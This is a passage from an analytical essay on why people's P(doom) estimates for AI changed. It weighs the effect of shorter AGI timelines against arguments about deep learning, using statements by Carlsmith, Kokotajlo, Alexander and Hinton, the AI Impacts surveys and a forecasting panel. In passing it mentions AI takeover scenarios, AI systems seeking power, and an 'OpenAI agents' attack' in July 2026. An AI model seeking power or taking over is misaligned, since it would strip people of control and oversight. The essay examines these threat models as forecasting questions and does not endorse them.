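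Timelines may have mattered less for Yudkowsky than for Hinton. In early 2023 a LessWrong commenter who grouped themself with Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that timelines had little to do with why the three were so much more pessimistic than staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The commenter knew people at the institute who gave a 50% chance of AGI by about 2038, and thought Yudkowsky's probability was higher. This is evidence about why the two groups disagreed, but timelines could still have made Yudkowsky more pessimistic than he used to be.

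The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, whose announcement referred to "current techniques", also combines the two kinds of argument. International Business Times highlights its claims that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level, that the goals set in training will not remain the ones that matter, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a network they have grown. The first claim is general, and the last is specific to methods like deep learning. Yudkowsky's most extreme public pessimism did come in the deep-learning era, as Barnett said, but in the same years the institute became disappointed with its research and AGI began to look closer. The timing therefore can't show that deep-learning arguments caused his pessimism.

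### Carlsmith and predictable updating

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. He did not revise the probabilities for the individual steps of his argument, but the original ones show how much timelines could have contributed to the increase.

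Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. He gave an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build it. For the remaining steps, he gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, a 65% chance that dangerous ones would then seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage, a 40% chance that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The first two probabilities multiply to 52% and the other four to just under 10%.

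If Carlsmith had become certain that the technology would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen to about 8%. If he had also become certain about the incentives, it would have reached 9.9%, still below his new figure. So a higher probability of arrival cannot by itself explain the revision. He must have raised at least one of the last four numbers, perhaps because he now expected AGI sooner and thought an early arrival more dangerous.

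Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose own estimate was then much higher, had argued to Carlsmith that the 10% figure could not be right for AI that arrived by 2035, because there would be few or no warning shots, institutions would be no more competent than during the COVID-19 pandemic, and AI would probably improve quickly once it neared human level. Carlsmith agreed that the pandemic was instructive, but he was less convinced that early arrival implied rapid improvement, and he still expected warning shots. If he later moved towards Kokotajlo's view, timelines could explain more of the increase than the arithmetic suggests.

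Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* discusses a different problem with estimates that keep rising. If people can foresee that coming evidence will alarm them, they should be alarmed already, because a basic rule of probability says that a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a woman puts P(doom) at 10%. She thinks there is an even chance that AI will be doing most office work in five years, and she knows she would raise her estimate to 30% if she saw this happen. Even if her estimate fell to zero otherwise, the average of her future estimates would be 15%, so her current 10% is too low given her own beliefs. She should either raise it now or decide that office automation would be less worrying than she thought.

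The rule also limits the probability people should give to a large increase in their own estimate. Someone whose estimate is 5% should think there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 50%, and at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 10%. So the doubling of Carlsmith's own estimate doesn't prove that he made a mistake earlier. A long series of increases would be more suspicious, especially if each one followed a development that the person had predicted.

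He also distinguishes what people conclude on reflection from what they feel. Someone can accept that very capable AI is coming and may be dangerous, yet find the idea unreal until they talk to a capable model. If their estimate then jumps, they may have learned very little from the model that they did not already expect. They are giving an old argument the weight they should have given it before. This is a third reason for estimates to rise along with AI progress. A deep learning model prompts the change, and the person may say that AGI now feels close, but their view of neural networks and their considered timelines may both be the same as before.

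The rule holds only when the event and the deadline stay the same. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2040 and puts conditional risk at 20% would, in 2026, estimate the risk over the next ten years at zero. In 2031 the same person would estimate it at 20%, because the next ten years would then include 2040. They could have predicted this rise exactly, and they would have made no mistake. Hinton's figure for the coming decade and Christiano's for the coming three years could rise partly because the period they cover moves forward, but Carlsmith's could not, because its deadline is fixed at 2070.

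### What language models changed for LessWrong members

In April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, a LessWrong member asked others how language models had changed their P(doom). Some cited how easy it had become to turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Others took language models as proof that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals.

The answer about agents could support either explanation. For people who had hoped that language models would remain passive tools, cheap agents removed a source of safety and so raised conditional risk. Cheap agents also brought useful autonomous systems closer. The answer about goals concerns one of the oldest general arguments, which deep learning only illustrated. People who already accepted that argument should have changed their estimates very little, while people who had doubted it learned something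 important about AI of any kind. They didn't need a new theory of how neural networks learn in either case.

In a related exchange that spring, one participant thought events were going better than their median forecast, yet had become more pessimistic. Much of their hope had rested on two unusually good futures, in which AI stalled before reaching human level or humanity handled the danger very competently. Both now looked unlikely, and this outweighed the disappearance of some very bad futures. Losing hope in a stall is a change in timelines, since a stall would have delayed or prevented AGI, while losing hope in a competent response is a judgement about companies and governments. These answers come from a small group of people who chose to reply, so they show which reasons people gave but not how common each was.

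### Kokotajlo's timelines and his 70%

In that same exchange Kokotajlo explained why he had lowered his P(doom) from 85% to 70%, which doubled his estimate of the chance of survival. Hinton and Bengio had said publicly that they were worried, the public had taken warnings about AI better than he expected, and the large companies were openly discussing superintelligence and regulation. He also mentioned some promising work on reading and steering what happens inside networks. His main reasons were political, so neither arguments about deep learning nor beliefs about when AGI will arrive account for this large change.

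Daniel Kokotajlo had expected the bad news of that spring, so it did not change his estimate. Companies were racing to build stronger systems and hobbyists were building agents, but his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* had already assumed something similar, with an AI takeover in 2027. This fits the rule of predictable updating, under which news that someone already expected should not change their estimate. He wrote that he felt much less certain of his P(doom) than of his timelines, and that he would be much more optimistic if he expected AGI later.

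His timelines have since moved in both directions. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland says that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that by the time it appeared, 2027 was only the most likely single year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that their medians were somewhat later.

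The group's forecasting model then gave Kokotajlo a median of late 2029 for the automated coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved this forward to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. The first reason listed in the update is a switch to a newer version of METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. This reason concerns the pace of progress and doesn't bear directly on whether AI would be safe.

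Forecast timelines have kept getting shorter. In November, Kokotajlo said that AI more competent than any human expert was more likely than not to emerge from an intelligence explosion before 2029, and that he expected superintelligence in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

His stated risk did not change with his timelines. It was 70% three years earlier, before his timelines lengthened and shortened, and *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction*, a blog post by gcoleman86 (2026), reports that he gave 70% again in a July 2026 interview. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an October article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports the same figure alongside a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029.

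This is weaker evidence against the timelines explanation than it seems. His 70% is an estimate of where the present course leads, with no deadline, and he has long thought AGI is very likely to arrive. So a change in his timelines would affect the 70% only if it changed the risk conditional on AGI arriving. The automated-coder median moved by about a year and a half. At one percentage point a year, the rate assumed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, that would change his estimate by less than two points, too little to notice in a number rounded to the nearest ten. His estimate of catastrophe by 2030 may have changed a lot over the same period without affecting the 70%.

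He evidently still thinks more time helps. In July 2026 his organisation published a plan under which the United States and China would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 so that researchers could solve alignment. A ten-year delay is long enough to visibly change conditional risk, even if eighteen months is not.

### Short timelines with a lower risk estimate

Scott Alexander, who wrote *My AI Opinions* and co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, puts his P(doom) at 20%, 50 percentage points below Kokotajlo's. He expects AGI a few years later than Kokotajlo does, but still gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. A gap of a few years can't plausibly explain such a large difference, so most of it must come from different estimates of the risk given AGI or from different definitions.

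Much of the gap between Alexander's estimate and Kokotajlo's comes from how they define the risk. Alexander's 20% is the chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate the human population. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. Together these make 44%, which is much closer to Kokotajlo's number.

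The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly technical. Alexander finds language models surprisingly friendly and thinks AI may become able to solve alignment before it becomes able to take over. He says he is probably more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety because he doesn't understand the proposed techniques well enough to see their flaws. His reasons include arguments about deep learning, and they lower his estimate of conditional risk even though he expects AGI fairly soon.

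Barnett has likewise kept a low estimate through several years of rapid progress. Replying to *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (2023), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone in the single digits, in percent. He gave a higher probability for human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. His more recent estimate of 1% is for a different event, the total extinction of intelligent life this century, so the lower number doesn't show that he has become less worried.

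Pope's 2023 estimate of about a 5% chance of doom and his later estimate with Belrose of a 0.1% or lower chance of spontaneous scheming both rest mainly on claims about how neural networks learn. Neither is a revision of an earlier estimate of the same event. They support the view that arguments about deep learning explain why well-informed people disagree, but they provide little evidence of why anyone's estimate changed.

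The same division appeared when Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize with Barnett. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040. Patel, who hosted the debate, reports that the two men agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either probability would justify preparing for enormous change. Settling the dates would not resolve another crux Patel identified, which is how well AIs would treat humans they greatly outnumbered and outthought, and whether the pleasantness of current models is evidence about this.

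### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Accounts from 2023 of why Hinton changed his mind and left Google vary, even though he had no reason to mislead. Time described his change of mind as a "slow eureka moment" that lasted through February, while in May he spoke of a sudden switch. Fortune reported that he had left Google specifically to share his concerns, but Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that he left partly because of his age. These accounts could all be true, because a short answer to an interviewer has to leave out most of the causes, and the one that makes the best story is likely to be kept. Each later retelling then draws on earlier ones as well as on memory.

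Some changes may have no particular cause. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having considered any new evidence. If a journalist asked someone with estimates that loose why they had said 33% in one interview and 66% in another, that person could easily find a respectable answer among hundreds of papers and incidents.

An estimate can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to evidence. Alexander's estimate was already 20% before he thought an international pause in AI development was realistic. He later gave a pause a 40% chance and noted that this should perhaps lower his estimate to 12%, but he kept it at 20%. He had some good reasons, including that a pause might only postpone the catastrophe and that pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer. But he also admitted that he rounds because people object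 to figures like 18%, and that he might be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. Few people admit this, and Kokotajlo's 70% and Hinton's 10–20% may have lasted so long for similar reasons.

An estimate is harder to change once it is tied to someone's public role. Kokotajlo and Christiano warn about AI as part of their work, while Barnett and Erdil run a company whose critics think it makes the danger worse. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop there. The incentive affects which reasons these people repeat and probably which changes of mind they announce, but it doesn't make any of them insincere. The sample is also skewed because reporters are more interested in a pioneer who becomes alarmed than in one who remains calm.

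Dates can help identify reasons that people found afterwards, because an event can't have produced an estimate made before it. The OpenAI agents' attack in July 2026 may illustrate the argument well, but it can't explain why Christiano gave about 50% for a careless development path in 2023. Hinton's account passes this check, because he changed his timelines at about the time that language models made their most visible advances. The timing doesn't prove that those advances changed his mind, since many other things happened in AI in early 2023.

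*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in November 2026, within days of a METR report on the acceleration of AI research. Better evidence would come from any estimates they wrote down, both before and after the report, of the risk if AGI arrived in the same fixed period. Those estimates would show whether the report changed anything besides when they expected AGI to arrive.

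## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Surveys include researchers who, unlike the people in the last section, have never spoken publicly about AI risk. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has used nearly the same questions since 2016. The project contacts people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asks them when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and how good or bad the results would be. HLMI means that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

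*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared survey answers from 2023 with earlier ones. Researchers answered the fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024, and it came out in September 2026. Its risk figures below come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

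| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Median 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 9% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | — | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

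Portfolio gives the 2024 answers to the extinction question but not to the question that assumes HLMI. The 10% therefore belongs in the last column and isn't comparable to the 5% from 2016, which answers a different question.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers using a slightly different definition of human-level machine intelligence. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013, including people who attended conferences on AGI. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by some time between 2040 and 2050, and about a one in three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 survey is 27%, the sum of the average answers for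 "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom's date is earlier than the one from the 2016 survey, but they asked different people about a less demanding kind of machine, so the difference doesn't show that researchers' timelines lengthened in between.

### What the risk questions measure

In the "extremely bad" question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents must assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers therefore estimate risk conditional on HLMI existing at some point.

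The extinction question makes no such assumption. AI Impacts asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so the answer should allow for the chance that nobody ever builds a sufficiently powerful AI. Each respondent randomly receives one of three versions of the question. The general version is in the table. Another concerns the same catastrophe resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and the third, added in 2023, covers the next 100 years.

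In 2023 the average probability given to such a catastrophe was 9% assuming HLMI and 16.2% without that assumption. If only HLMI could cause it, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Some respondents may have been thinking of weaker AI, or may have counted a permanent loss of human control as "on balance bad". Dividing 100% among five outcomes may also lead people to give each one a modest share. Whatever the reason for the gap, it can't be used to work out how likely researchers think HLMI is.

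A second oddity in the extinction questions is that, in 2023, the average probability was 19.4% for a catastrophe from losing control of AI but 16.2% for an AI catastrophe of any kind. The general figure should be at least as high, because it includes loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, but with 661 and 1,321 respondents, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause seems to have made the catastrophe more believable. The wording changed the average by about three points, more than the general version's average changed in any year.

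### An earlier date without a higher risk

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. In the fourteen months between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many AI researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. The median answer stayed at 5% on both the question that assumes HLMI and the general extinction question.

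The pure timelines explanation predicts a steady conditional risk. If arguments about deep learning had persuaded researchers in general that AGI would be more dangerous than they had thought, the answers to the "extremely bad" question should have risen, especially in a year when almost everyone in the field was looking at language models. But both explanations are meant to account for a rise in concern, and these medians did not rise.

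The surveys could hardly have shown a change in risk estimates caused by timelines alone. The question that assumes HLMI will exist is designed to exclude the effect of arrival dates. The general extinction question allows for that effect but has no deadline, so an earlier date would barely change the answers of people who already expected HLMI eventually.

The respondents also did not answer as if an early HLMI would be much more dangerous than a late one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes a rate of one percentage point a year. At that rate, a date 13 years earlier would add 13 points to conditional risk, which is more than the whole average estimate in 2023. Most researchers may think the date matters far less than that, or they may not have connected the two questions. Something they saw in the new models may also have reassured them about as much as the shorter wait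 alarmed them, in which case deep-learning arguments would have pushed their estimates down.

Some of their other beliefs about the period after HLMI were just as steady, even though their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed a lot. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress within those two years was 20% each time.

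### What the medians can hide

The median is a poor measure of change in these surveys because people answer in round numbers. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 45 answer below 5%, ten answer exactly 5%, and 45 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If six of the ten change their answer to 10%, the median doubles, though the average rises by only 0.3 points. If instead all 45 people at the top doubled their estimates, the median would stay at 5%. Ruling out changes like these requires both the average and the share of people answering 10% or more.

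The surveys show no clear rise in concern from 2022 to 2023. On the question that assumes HLMI, the average answer fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, chance alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point fall in that share. The average answer to the general extinction question barely changed, but only 149 people answered it in 2022. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four, so they don't rule out a moderate increase in concern.

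Estimates seem to have risen slightly in 2024. On the general extinction question, the median went from 5% to 10% and the average from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio also reports that across all three versions of the question, the 2024 average was 18.2% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. For 2023, weighting the three versions by their numbers of respondents gives an average of 16.6%, and the share answering 10% or more must have been between 44% and 48%. If the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023, and the versions were divided among respondents in a similar way, the change in the average is about twice what one would expect from chance. A real increase is therefore likely, but only of a percentage point or two, and the median doubled mostly because a few per cent of respondents crossed from 5% to 10%.

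Earlier timelines do not obviously explain this increase. The HLMI date moved five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, but it had moved much more the year before, when the risk estimates hardly changed. The risk question has no deadline, so most of the increase probably came from respondents seeing more risk if very powerful AI arrives, from more of them believing it will arrive eventually, or from a change in who answered. Even the first of these would not by itself show that arguments about deep learning caused the increase.

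Answers to other questions in 2024 did not all shift toward greater worry. The share of researchers who would feel most optimistic if AI progress were "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, and the share who preferred faster progress fell from 38% to 34%. But the share who thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share who thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%.

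The four surveys predate the AI incidents and public warnings of 2026, so they would not show any sharp rise in researchers' concern since then.

### Different people each time

Each survey uses a new sample, so the average could change because different people answered. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its invitations from people who had published at two conferences to those who had published in six conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion, so it is unlikely to explain that year's lower average. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

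A growing field could also raise the average, because newcomers seem to be more worried. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. The leading AI companies also publish less at these venues now, so the surveys probably reach too few of their researchers, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the average.

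Surveying the same people again would settle much of this. Zhang and colleagues did so with some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, and the researchers they contacted for the first time had similar beliefs about AI progress. This is some evidence that a new sample does not necessarily produce different forecast dates. But the survey came before ChatGPT and GPT-4, so we can learn little from it about how people responded to them.

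### Which arrival date

AI Impacts also asks some respondents when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents expect this much later than HLMI, although one would expect the two to happen at around the same time. The year by which they gave full automation a 50% chance was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2023 date was 69 years after the one for HLMI, which was 2047, and the 2024 date was still 56 years after.

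Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations doesn't. Before answering the occupations question, respondents also consider when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may lead them to give later dates.

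The timelines explanation makes different predictions depending on whether the forecast date is for HLMI or full automation. In 2022, researchers already thought HLMI was more likely than not to arrive within 100 years (by 2122), so moving its date earlier would add little to their estimate of the risk over that period. In the same year, they thought full automation was less likely than not to arrive within 100 years, but by 2023 they thought it slightly more likely than not. The same change of opinion about AI progress could therefore add noticeably to the 100-year risk. Neither prediction can be checked, because AI Impacts didn't ask about risk within 100 years until 2023.

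Even the HLMI date depends on the format of the question. Half the respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half give its probability after fixed numbers of years. In 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. That difference is bigger than the 13-year change from 2022, but it doesn't explain the change, because AI Impacts gave both formats equal weight in both years. Even the second format's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

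AI Impacts combines the answers by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. It publishes the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how both the fitting and the averaging depend on the analyst's judgement. Small changes to the code and data cleaning had already moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059, which Portfolio still gives, to 2060. That one-year shift is trivial, but it is as large as the entire change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

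The averages also don't show whether the researchers who expect HLMI soonest worry most. The anonymised individual answers from 2023 are public, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for studying them. The closest published comparison is between groups. Respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median estimates of extinction or disempowerment were higher. This fits the idea that short timelines raise risk estimates, but the groups may differ in many other ways, including how they understood the questions. An analysis of individuals would face a similar problem.

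Testing the technical explanation directly would require asking researchers repeatedly what traits they expect neural networks to have. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Most respondents therefore accepted the technical case's premise that AI systems are opaque, but doubted the premise most closely tied to takeover, that these systems will seek power. The technical explanation would have much stronger support if later surveys found that expectations of power seeking had risen along with conditional risk.

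### Objections to the surveys

Critics have mostly disputed the level of the estimates. Some, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, object to how AI Impacts frames its questions. The worry is that asking about extinction suggests it is a real possibility, and that someone who has never thought about it may then feel obliged to give a number above zero. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics also think the preoccupation with speculative dangers draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy.

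Ezra Karger and colleagues found in an experiment that estimates of extinction risk from AI can depend heavily on how the question is asked. They gave some college graduates examples of very unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "one in X". These graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

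Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million, but thought only whole percentages were allowed, would enter 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which are even harder to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. And if thinking about unlikely events were enough to lower estimates, people who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower ones, but their estimates were similar or somewhat higher. This last point is weaker, because people who found the danger believable were more likely to keep thinking about it.

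Another objection is that worried researchers are more likely to take part. Grace accepts that this is probably true of people who work on AI safety, but there are few of them. The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is the answers of people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the headline figure, but doesn't show that people who have barely considered a question answer it well.

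Grace admits that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and that it is unclear which catastrophes they have in mind. Some experts mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, so reports that call the whole estimate a "risk of extinction" may be misleading.

The framing objection matters less for explaining a change in concern than for estimating its level. If AI Impacts keeps the same wording, and that wording inflates every answer by the same proportion, the surveys will still show the right direction of change. But the effect of the wording could change between surveys. By late 2023, respondents had seen a year of headlines about AI and human extinction, so the same sentence may have seemed less strange to them than it had to people in 2016. Given that, it is a little surprising that the 2023 estimates did not go up.

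An open question avoids suggesting an answer. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still be more concerned about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening. The survey's size suggests that it is the one by O'Donovan and colleagues that Grace discusses. If so, it also has weaknesses. Grace, who runs the rival survey, points out that only 4% of those invited responded, that O'Donovan and colleagues were not transparent about how they chose whom to invite, and that they apparently excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. Repeating an open question every year would still be worthwhile, since extinction could become the main concern of many more researchers while the median probability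 stayed the same.

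## Forecasting panels and surveys of the safety community

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022. Unlike AI Impacts, it surveys the same people repeatedly, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in June 2025 and should run until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. It also has 60 superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Every month they answer a new set of questions, called a wave, and explain their answers in writing.

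### When the panel expects AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panel members estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AGI to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

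The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach such agreement this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. Including the 20% chance of no such agreement this century, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and an even chance only in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

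The panel's first repeated question, also in this wave, was about AI's importance rather than its danger. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

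Panel members now expect AI to have a somewhat larger impact. But a technology as important as agriculture could be wonderful or disastrous, so we can infer little from this result about whether their risk estimates changed.

Their expectations will probably rise further. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the wave opened, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model before the wave closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

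### A slow world and a fast one

The next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about catastrophe. Members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This outcome is less severe than the usual meaning of P(doom), because humanity could survive it, but the question leaves out a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths.

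The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians without either assumption.

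| AI-caused catastrophe by | No assumption | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The median estimate for 2100 is still five times higher in the rapid world than in the slow one. If the pace of progress mattered only because it determines whether AGI arrives before the deadline, this gap should mostly have closed by then, because the slow world would have had another 70 years to build AGI. If the risk given AGI were 10% in both worlds, a total risk of 2% in the slow world would imply only a 20% chance of AGI there before 2100. That seems low for experts whose overall median is 80%, although someone nearly certain of AGI in every faster world could hold both estimates.

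The typical expert on the panel probably thinks that AGI would be considerably more dangerous if it came soon. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. This is one of the three ways an earlier arrival date can raise a risk estimate.

These answers also suggest how much a change in timelines alone could raise a risk estimate. Suppose a panel member considers only these two worlds, accepts the median risks for both, and raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50% without changing her mind about neural networks. Her risk estimate for 2100 rises from 3.6% to 6%, and her estimate for 2030 roughly doubles, from 0.26% to 0.54%.

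Speed alone doesn't explain the difference between the worlds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts: people use them to answer questions about cause and effect. The forecasters may have been reacting partly to how easy AGI must be to build if it arrives by 2030. This hardly matters for explaining why estimates rise, because anyone who learns that AGI is close also learns how easy it must be to build.

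Panel members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prevent a large one. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some members expected such events to force governments to act before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. This disagreement is about politics, so a person could change their mind about it, and change their risk estimate a good deal, without changing their beliefs about deep learning or when AGI will arrive.

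The institute doesn't seem to have published a second round of answers to the catastrophe questions, so we can't yet tell whether panel members whose timelines shortened also raised their risk estimates. The existing answers only show how much more danger members see if AI progresses quickly.

Some critics think such numbers should not be relied on heavily. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities of AI extinction, unlike most forecasts, do not come from any validated method. One of its authors advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable, because he objects to forecasts of extinction, not to forecasting in general. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, similarly argues that the usual way to judge forecasters, setting a deadline and waiting, is unsatisfactory when the forecast is human extinction. But smaller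 losses can be observed, and he thinks we might learn something about larger ones from them.

We can ask why an estimate changed even if it is inaccurate. But if people hold their numbers so loosely that they would give different ones on different days, some apparent changes of mind would be noise. Asking several hundred people the same question twice would help, because random changes should mostly cancel out.

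### The Summit on Existential Security

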